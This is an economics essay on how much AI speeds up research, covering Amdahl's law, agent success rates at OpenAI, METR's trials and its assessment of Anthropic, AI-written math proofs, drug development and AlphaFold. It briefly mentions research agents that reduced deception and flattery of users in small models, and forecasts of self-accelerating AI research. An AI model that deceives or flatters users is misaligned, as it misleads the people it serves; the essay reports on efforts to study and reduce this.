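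As with computing, the tasks that AI makes cheap should take a shrinking share of costs, however many tasks it can do. Jones finds this reassuring for workers, because high pay goes to whatever remains scarce. But if AI keeps taking over the scarce tasks too, the computer's small share of income does not guarantee that people will keep a large one.

Firms will probably also have to reorganise again. The Richmond Fed says that AI is spreading faster than personal computers and the internet did at a similar stage, probably in part because most workers already have a computer. But a firm that subscribes to an AI service in an afternoon may still need years to change how it makes decisions. Many of the early adopters that McElheran and colleagues studied already had extensive digital systems, and productivity still fell on average.

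The small gain from computing is a much weaker guide to AI's effect, because computers took on new tasks only as fast as people could write programs for them, and AI has loosened that limit. If AI can do only work done on a screen, its effect could still resemble the surge of 1995–2004 on a larger scale, with several years of fast growth followed by a return to something like the old rate. For growth to stay high, AI would have to keep taking on new tasks, including physical ones that computers have barely affected.

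## Observed results in software, mathematics and AI research

Almost all the work in software, mathematics and AI research is done on a computer, so an AI model can take over a step without needing a robot or waiting for a cell culture to grow. If bottlenecks are weak anywhere, they should be weak in these fields. The evidence comes from company records, trials with programmers, and counts of code, proofs and papers, but very little of it directly measures how fast a field is advancing.

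### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks how often AI agents, which are models that can use a computer and work through many-step tasks on their own, finish the work its researchers give them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, agents working without anyone stepping in completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

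Agents' success rate varies widely with the kind of work. The extremes reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) are 79 per cent on tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and 25 per cent on tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed during the year. If researchers first delegated equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks, and later delegated four monitoring tasks for every serving task, the overall success rate would rise from 52 to 68 per cent even if the agents were no better. OpenAI acknowledges that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement.

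In October, researchers also used agents eleven times as much as before. Agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. These figures measure inputs to research, so a day an agent spends on a useless experiment adds as much to them as a day that leads to a discovery.

### Amdahl's law

A high success rate on some tasks can have little effect on the speed of a whole project. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about computer programs in 1967, and it applies equally to people's work. If a task takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, then

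overall speed-up = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + …)

This is a weighted harmonic mean of the individual speed-ups, and people now call it Amdahl's law.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, with 8 hours of monitoring, 12 hours of coding and 20 hours of everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Agents make the monitoring five times as fast and the coding three times as fast. The same work now takes 1.6 + 4 + 20 = 25.6 hours, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as fast. Averaging the speed-ups, weighted by the original hours, would give 2.4. Even if monitoring and coding took no time, the researcher would only be twice as fast.

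The speed-up from using an agent depends on more than its success rate, because someone has to check its work and redo what it got wrong. The next table is based on the assumptions that checking a task takes a fifth as long as doing it, that the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch, and that delegated tasks originally took up half of the researcher's time.

| Agent's success rate | Time still needed for the delegated tasks | Speed-up of the whole job |
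|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95% | 1.03 times |
| 46% | 74% | 1.15 times |
| 79% | 41% | 1.4 times |
| 100% | 20% | 1.7 times |

On these assumptions, the 46 per cent success rate makes the researcher only 15 per cent faster. The gain would be larger if failed attempts produced something useful, or if cheap agents let the researcher try things that would not otherwise be worth the time.

Dubach (2026) applies Amdahl's law to commercial software and puts coding at 25 to 35 per cent of development work. Doubling the speed of coding would therefore speed up development by 14 to 21 per cent, and making coding instantaneous would speed up development by 33 to 54 per cent.

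In the task models, Amdahl's law is the case where σ = 0 and workers move freely to the remaining tasks. A higher σ makes little difference when the speed-ups are modest. In the 40-hour example, raising σ from 0 to 0.5 increases the overall speed-up from 1.6 to 1.7. But if monitoring and coding were infinitely fast, the same change in σ would increase the overall speed-up from 2 to 4.

OpenAI expects the same shift in its own laboratory. In its September report, OpenAI wrote that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. In the example, tasks other than monitoring and coding grow from half of working time to 78 per cent. OpenAI adds that computing power also limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

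Kremer's O-ring model describes another weakness of long projects. If a project has ten steps and an agent does each one properly 83 per cent of the time, it gets all ten right only about 16 per cent of the time. The latest result in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which tests agents on entire freelance projects, is close to that. Anthropic's Fable 5 did work at least as good as a human professional's on 15.8 per cent of the projects. When the test came out less than eight months earlier, the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

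### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that its staff each added eight times as much code per day to its shared systems in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate how much more research each person was doing. Kwa (2026) assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time sensibly.

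More code can come from faster coding or from more hours spent on it. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between code and other research work is 1, researchers spend the same hours coding, so eight times as much code means that coding became eight times as fast, and research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If σ is lower, researchers move time from coding to other work, so coding must have become much more than eight times as fast to produce the same amount of code.

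| σ | Coding must be faster by | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

Nobody knows the value of σ, but the estimate in the last column hardly depends on it. The table also provides some evidence about σ. At σ = 0, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, however fast they could write it. At σ = 0.3, they would now spend less than two hours a week on coding, which Kwa finds implausibly low. He concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5.

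That conclusion depends on each line of new code being as useful as a line of the old. In METR's early trial with programmers, the ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task with it. If Anthropic now uses 1.83 times as much code for the same work, which is Kwa's central figure, its output of useful code has risen only about 4.4 times. A σ of 0.3 would then require coding to be about 20 times as fast and to take up 11 per cent of researchers' time, which is much easier to believe.

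People may also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws a map of every task in a project. A reader who replied to Kwa described a similar problem at work, where colleagues can test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone multiplied research output per person by about 2.5, though he says some of his colleagues disagree with the analysis.

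AI research speeds up by less than the increase in output per researcher, because experiments also need chips. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on computing to the power 0.45. Under this formula, 2.8 times the research labour with a fixed number of chips makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. An eightfold rise in code therefore leads to less than a twofold rise in the pace of research, and the increase would be smaller still if researchers and chips were harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes.

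### Trials with programmers

Company records can't show how the same people would have done without AI, a problem that randomised trials avoid. METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes how 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with METR deciding at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

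That result is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. But the gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is still a reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate their own gains. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Even an accurate estimate of time saved can mislead if the tasks had little value, so METR's later survey of AI users, from May, asked separately about gains in speed and in value.

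Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, say this probably made the measured gain too low, since the people who refused to take part are likely to be those who benefit most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who applied. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. The researchers concluded that the data were too unreliable to show the current effect of AI.

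The newest trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two AI models and has no group without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program for training a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

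This is a large gain from replacing one AI model with a better one, and the total gain over working without AI is presumably larger. But the result comes from a pilot with a single task that has an obvious measure of success. A researcher who has to decide which program is worth speeding up may gain much less.

Outside such trials, the evidence for whole teams is mixed. Dubach reports that DORA, a research programme on software delivery, linked AI use to more frequent releases but also to more instability. These findings are correlations, and early adopters may differ from other teams in many ways. Dubach argues that working out what customers need, reviewing code and testing it still hold teams back.

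### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that, by the company's own measure, its AI model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised.

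The measure is based on about 15,000 tasks that Anthropic took from its work records, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude did none of the work entirely on its own, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. Anthropic weights the tasks by how long people spend on them, which is the right weighting for Amdahl's law. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude led took no human time and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the other tasks would increase that figure, while the time people spend supervising Claude would reduce it. Claude also produced the ratings, so errors in its judgement of its own work could affect the result.

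For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure the speed of AI progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They used an index that combines many tests of AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

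METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which would mean AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the 1.8 from Kwa's calculation, though both figures are rough and Kwa's covers only AI's help with coding.

This is the most direct evidence so far that partial automation can speed up a whole field of research, but it is far from conclusive. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests. The index covers well-defined tasks, which may improve faster than the broader skills that most work requires. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

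It is harder to judge whether the acceleration will last. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. But outsiders cannot check this finding, because the removed material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out.

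Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress is equally consistent with that outcome and with a temporary growth spurt. Which one follows depends on whether AI research has crossed the threshold for a software explosion.

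### Running experiments and choosing them

The work left to people at these companies is mostly deciding what to do. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' judgement. The interviews covered ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers credited to people. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

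AI agents can already find good ideas when a test can score the ideas. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that did alignment research, which aims to make AI models behave as their developers intend. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery of the user, in small open models. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

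These ten problems suit an agent well because each failure is measurable and experiments on small models take little compute. The agent can try a method, look at the score and try another. Its results are strong evidence that AI can automate this part of research, including the invention of new methods. They are weaker evidence about problems that nobody yet knows how to measure, or about whether the methods would work on much larger models.

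AI has done much worse at judging research ideas before anyone has tried them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked them to choose one from each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. A model that guessed would do that well about one time in 25, so even the best result is only modest evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

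The gap is a problem for forecasts that extrapolate from coding to all of research, because the newer models are much better at coding but apparently no better at judging research proposals. However, the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. Good judgement also matters less if experiments are cheap, because an agent can then run both proposals instead of choosing between them. A company that can afford only one large training run still has to choose.

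### Proofs that a computer can check

Research in mathematics requires no physical tests or rationing of chips between experiments, and a computer can check a finished proof. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of results (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*). Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Each took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription at the time, according to an estimate in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026).

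If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems. That rate is very useful if a computer can pick out the good attempts, because a failed attempt then uses only some computing time. Otherwise, mathematicians would have to read every attempt, and the rate would be of little use.

The Xena Project (2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean, the proof checker that Agrawal and colleagues discuss, verifies the steps. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but that is usually much quicker than reading the whole proof. In these cases, AI and Lean have moved most of the checking, an essential task in mathematics, from people to machines.

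Errors in the other manuscripts are harder to find. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day. A complete Lean proof would have exposed such an error at once. At a week per manuscript, one mathematician would need nearly eight years to check the roughly 400 manuscripts without proof code.

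That backlog could disappear as AI gets better at writing proof code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company consulted an independent group of mathematicians on how to release the results and promises better citations and exposition. These matter because other mathematicians have to understand a result before they can build on it. The number of manuscripts does not show how many will lead to further work.

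### Papers and repairs that wait for people

Most fields have no automatic checker like Lean. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the limit a stopgap in response to AI and says that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

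The rate of new papers doubled in two years, but the moderators' complaint suggests that much of the increase is in papers that add little, and that paper counts therefore overstate scientific progress. The limit is also a bottleneck that can slow good work along with bad, since a researcher with three important results in one month now has to hold one back.

Software security has a similar backlog. AI has become very good at finding flaws that attackers could use, and Anthropic keeps a public list of those its models have found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws on the list marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed.

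The true share may be higher, because some reports are recent and maintainers may repair a flaw before anyone updates the list. But someone still has to confirm each flaw, write a repair that does not break anything else, and persuade users to install it. AI can help write and test the repair, so part of this delay may be temporary. A maintainer who does not trust the AI's work will want to read the change before accepting it, and the repair does not protect users until they install it.

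## Observed results in laboratory science and medicine

A programmer can test a bug fix within minutes, but a biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow, and a doctor may follow patients for a year before knowing whether a drug works. If physical steps limit what AI can do for research, the limit should show up most clearly in medicine.

### From target to approved drug

Drug developers start with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on it, improve the molecule, and test it in animals. Phase 1 trials then check its safety, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials test for signs of benefit in patients, and Phase 3 trials measure benefits and harms in hundreds or thousands of them. Finally, a regulator reviews the evidence.

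In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues, then mostly at the drug company Eli Lilly, published typical figures for each step of drug development. Trials have become more expensive since then, but the figures are still useful for working out where AI could help because they cover time, cost and failure together.

| Step | Typical time | Chance of passing | Cost per candidate | Has AI shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
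| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | 1 year | 80% | $1 million | yes, in some projects |
| Turning it into a promising lead | 1.5 years | 75% | $2.5 million | yes, in some projects |
| Improving the lead | 2 years | 85% | $10 million | yes, in some projects |
| Animal and safety tests | 1 year | 69% | $5 million | little sign of it |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 years | 54% | $15 million | little sign of it |
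| Phase 2 | 2.5 years | 34% | $40 million | little sign of it |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 years | 70% | $150 million | little sign of it |
| Application and review | 1.5 years | 91% | $40 million | little sign of it |

Developing a drug takes 13.5 years. Multiplying the chances of success at the last four stages gives about 12 per cent, so a company has to put between eight and nine drugs into human trials for each one that reaches patients. Including the cost of failures, each approved drug costs $873 million, of which $592 million goes to human trials and review.

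### Rentosertib

The best-documented drug from AI so far is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine is developing for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive and usually fatal scarring of the lungs. AI identified the target, a protein called TNIK, and helped design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from discovering the target to nominating a candidate for further development. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the industry standard for the same steps as three to five years.

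The reported cost of reaching that point was only about $150,000, but *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* notes that both the time and the cost are the industry's own figures. They also cover a single drug, which is well known because it did well. A fair estimate of what AI saves would include the projects that failed.

Insilico completed its first human testing 30 months after it began looking for a target, according to AJMC, a medical news publisher. The Phase 2 trial in China started in April 2023, according to the trade magazine GEN. Its 71 patients received either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 millilitres on average,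 while those on the placebo lost 20.3.

This is an encouraging result for a disease in which lung capacity normally only falls. But the trial had just 18 patients on the highest dose and 17 on the placebo, and 12 weeks is a short time in an illness that lasts for years. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity among the drug's rare side effects, and a trial this small could easily underestimate how often it occurs.

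Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of Phase 3 in July. According to the company's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the first patient received a dose on 9 September, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

The 30 months, the 41 months between the start of Phase 2 and the start of Phase 3, and another three to four years add up to at least nine to ten years. Without AI, at the industry's usual speed, the early work would have taken one and a half to three and a half years longer. So AI may have cut the total by roughly 15 to 25 per cent, which is valuable to patients but not a radical change in how long drug development takes.

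Each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks, about 7 per cent of the 41 months. The rest of the time presumably went on finding patients, analysing and publishing results, raising money and planning the next trial. Much of the delay in human testing therefore comes from this work rather than from the time the biology takes.

### Removing every year before human trials

If AI did all the work before human trials instantly, the time to an approved drug would fall from 13.5 years to 8 on Paul's figures, a reduction of 41 per cent. AI that only finds and designs molecules could save no more time than this, and even this figure assumes that no animal testing is needed.

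Getting each drug 5.5 years sooner is a level effect. Drugs that would have arrived in 2040 arrive in the mid-2030s, but the number approved each year may not stay higher afterwards. To sustain a higher number, developers would have to run more trials or have fewer of them fail.

Better prediction could help most by reducing failures. If AI chose better targets and molecules, and the chance of passing Phase 2 doubled from 34 to 68 per cent, each approved drug would need about four candidates in human trials instead of between eight and nine. This would save doctors and patients from spending years on drugs that were going to fail, even though AI would not run or shorten any trials. Agrawal and colleagues include this effect in their model, where the stages of research multiply together.

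The next table applies this to a company with a fixed budget, using Paul's costs throughout.

| Change | Years to an approved drug | Approved drugs for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 1 |
| Everything before human trials is instant and free | 8 | 1.5 times |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 68% | 13.5 | 1.5 times |
| Both | 8 | 2 times |
| Early work is instant and free, and no drug ever fails | 8 | 3.6 times |
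| As above, and trials take half the time and money | 4.75 | 6.1 times |

Doubling the success rate of one phase increases the number of successful drugs per dollar as much as eliminating the cost of early research. But even perfect choice of drugs would increase that number only 3.6 times, well short of the tenfold speed-up that Benjamin Jones calls transformative, because trials of the successful drugs would still cost money. The calculation omits interest on money tied up for years, and including it would make speed more valuable. It also counts every drug equally, although a cure for dementia is worth far more than a slightly better painkiller.

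Better drugs could make trials smaller. The number of patients needed to detect a drug's effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. But safety testing limits how small a trial can be. However good the drug is, a trial has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand.

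Human genetics provides some evidence that selection can improve this much. Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that drugs whose targets have genetic support are 2.6 times as likely as other drugs to get from Phase 1 to approval. That difference comes from knowing more at the start. There is less evidence on AI itself. In a 2024 count by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, drugs that AI had helped to discover passed Phase 1 80 to 90 per cent of the time, far above Paul's 54 per cent, but passed Phase 2 only about 40 per cent of the time. The Phase 2 figure comes from about ten drugs, so it is compatible with no improvement. From these results, I think AI has become good at designing molecules that behave well in the body, but is so far less good at identifying which proteins to target.

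### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, comes closest to a clean experiment on automating one research task. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, which largely determine what they do. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost around $100,000. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's genetic sequence, often almost as accurately and at almost no cost.

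Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that laboratories deposited about as many experimental structures after computer predictions became available as before, and good journals kept publishing them. They had expected that experimenters might stop solving structures that a computer could predict, or move on to those it predicts badly, but neither happened to any great extent.

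Researchers did change how they worked. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they can save a lot of effort by starting from the known shape of a similar protein. Before 2021 this was difficult for unusual proteins, which had no similar known structure. Hill and Stein looked at structures without a close relative that were solved this way and for which researchers named the starting model. By the end of the study period, more than half of these used an AlphaFold prediction, so AI output had become an input to the researchers' work rather than a replacement for it.

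Hill and Stein are cautious about concluding that AI and experiments are complements. Experts with permanent jobs may keep doing the work they trained for even when it is no longer the best use of their time, and better models may still replace them.

The effects on neighbouring fields were larger. Only about 8 per cent of the roughly 570,000 well-catalogued proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so its predictions provided new structural information about the rest. Hill and Stein compared the two groups from 2017 to 2024 and found that basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to those with known structures. The relative increase reached 35 to 40 per cent by 2024.

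This is good evidence that missing structures had been holding some research back, but it does not show how much total research increased. If two groups of proteins each attract 100 papers a year, and scientists move ten papers' worth of effort from the first to the second, the second group gains 22 per cent relative to the first while the total stays at 200.

Hill and Stein found no significant increase in early drug development work on the newly illuminated proteins. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a given protein, which is one of the first steps towards a drug. The estimates are noisy, and companies keep many of their tests private, so the study could have missed a modest increase.

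Slow trials and cautious regulators cannot explain this, because the binding tests come years before either. Hill and Stein also doubt the explanation that scientists had already solved the structures of all the useful targets, since by one estimate drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins and approved drugs target only about 15 per cent of them. They think it more likely that a structure is not enough. Before a company spends money on a protein, it wants to know what the protein does and whether changing it would help patients, which takes experiments on cells and animals. Papers linking the new proteins to disease have increased sharply, so the drug work may be delayed.

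The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) reported more favourable results from an analysis of 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. According to Google DeepMind (2025), which supported the study, researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 per cent more novel structures, and clinical articles were twice as likely to cite work linked to AlphaFold as typical work in structural biology. The study measured only associations, however. Hill and Stein cite research by Zhengyi Yu showing that structural biologists who were already highly productive were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. This could account for much of the 40 per cent, and would also explain why users looked so much more productive while the total number of structures hardly changed.

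### More hypotheses than tests

General-purpose AI models have spread much more widely than AlphaFold, but scientists mostly use them away from the bench. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), whose lead authors include Benjamin Jones, covers about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis and writing were the main uses, and physical tasks hardly appeared, according to the Korean-language summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Researchers surveyed for the report considered coming up with ideas and collecting data the most important parts of their work, but used Claude relatively little for either.

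The report also compares fields using scenarios from an economic model, not measurements. In statistics and computer science, research output could be about twice as high with AI's present abilities, and 15 to 16 times as high if AI did every step that is not physical. Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) adds that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

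If AI speeds up thinking but not testing, untested ideas should pile up, and there are signs that they do. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

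Scientists in the same survey reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI. In a 45-hour week, that would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. This average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so the average for all scientists is presumably lower. Among those who save time, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the saving checking AI output, according to Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026).

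All these answers warrant caution. Google sells AI to scientists, and the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may attract people who already like using AI. The programmers in METR's trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and there is no obvious reason to expect biologists to estimate their time savings more accurately. A backlog can also grow for reasons other than AI, such as a grant ending or a technician leaving.

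Even if the survey answers are accurate, a growing backlog of untested ideas is compatible with either faster discovery or no improvement. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, and AI raises its supply from 20 to 40. The backlog now grows by 30 ideas a year instead of 10, but the laboratory can also choose its ten from twice as many. It will discover more with the same equipment if it can tell good ideas from bad ones; otherwise, the extra ideas don't help. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu says that the survey did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the scientists also said that AI encourages them to take on safer projects, which is not what one would hope for from a larger choice of ideas.

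### Robots at the bench

When experiments are waiting to be run, the obvious response is to automate them. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that moved around an ordinary laboratory and used the same instruments as human researchers. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, with software choosing each batch based on earlier results. The search found mixtures of catalysts about six times as active as those it started with.

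That is an impressive rate, but the chemistry was well suited to it. Each experiment was short, used much the same procedure, and produced a single number.

In 2023, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, reported making 41 new inorganic materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days. A group of chemists and materials scientists re-examined the data and argued that none of the materials was new, largely because the automated analysis had misread the X-ray patterns of the products. The robot had sped up the mixing and heating, but the bottleneck was identifying the products reliably.

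James Zou, who builds virtual laboratories run by AI at Stanford, told Peter Hall that automated laboratories still handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive, and it is quite hard for them to cost less than a graduate student who can pipette, look after mice and notice that a freezer has failed.

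Even a cheap, versatile robot would mainly add capacity, which does little to speed up experiments that must be done in sequence. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) examines what would limit science if AI did all computer work better than people. The limits it lists include physical access to experiments, choosing what to do, validating results, and institutional decisions. A laboratory robot would address only the first of these.

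### How much of the delay is rules?

Anthropic writes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that many aspects of faster drug development "have more to do with policy and operational bottlenecks" than with better science. The development of covid-19 vaccines offers some support for this. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer about two months after scientists published the virus's genome, and US regulators authorised it nine months later. Developers overlapped trial phases that normally follow one another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

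Other drugs can achieve only some of that speed. The virus was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine with the placebo. Lung scarring progresses slowly, so even under different rules a trial could not observe a year's decline in a month.

Rules on trials would matter more if AI had already shortened the earlier stages of drug development. Today, halving the length of the three trial phases would cut Paul's 13.5 years by 24 per cent. If AI had first removed all the time before human trials, the same reform would cut the remaining eight years by 41 per cent.

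Trials that share a control group could save more time than faster regulatory review, which gets more attention. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced vouchers that would shorten its review of selected drugs from ten to twelve months to one or two. For one of those drugs, this saves about 6 per cent of the time the whole process takes. Testing four drugs in separate trials, each with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on a placebo, takes 800 patients, but testing them against a single placebo group takes 500. Britain's RECOVERY trial compared several covid treatments using a shared control group, and it took about three months to establish that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives.

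A more drastic proposal is to approve drugs on early signs of benefit, such as a change in a blood test or a scan, and confirm the benefit later. The FDA has allowed this for serious diseases since 1992. It can save years, and AI might help find measurements that predict how patients will do. But the prediction can be wrong. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on this basis in 2011. A larger trial found in 2019 that it did not work, but it stayed on the market until 2023.

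## Simulations and forecasts of growth

Faster research raises national output only once its ideas reach ordinary production, and higher output can then fund more research. Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop by adding the production of ideas to the task model they used for US growth since 1950. Results from other models range from almost no change within ten years to growth above 20 per cent a year, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

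### From ideas to machines and back

In the simulation, a single stock of ideas makes both machines and people more productive. When the stock grows by 1 per cent, machines get about 4.1 per cent better at their tasks and people get 0.5 per cent better. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output, and a fixed share of output pays for research, which produces more ideas. New ideas get harder to find over time, and the simulation sets the parameter for this, β, at 3, based on Bloom and colleagues' work.

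In the model, research uses the same goods and services as everything else, so machines take over production and research at the same pace. The model therefore cannot represent AI automating research first, as may be happening at AI companies.

### Three endings

Past data show how fast machines have taken over tasks, but not whether some tasks will always need a person. Jones and Tonetti therefore simulate three possibilities.

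If machines eventually do every task, all income goes to the owners of capital and growth explodes. But if 3 per cent of tasks always need a person, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero and growth slows to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve.

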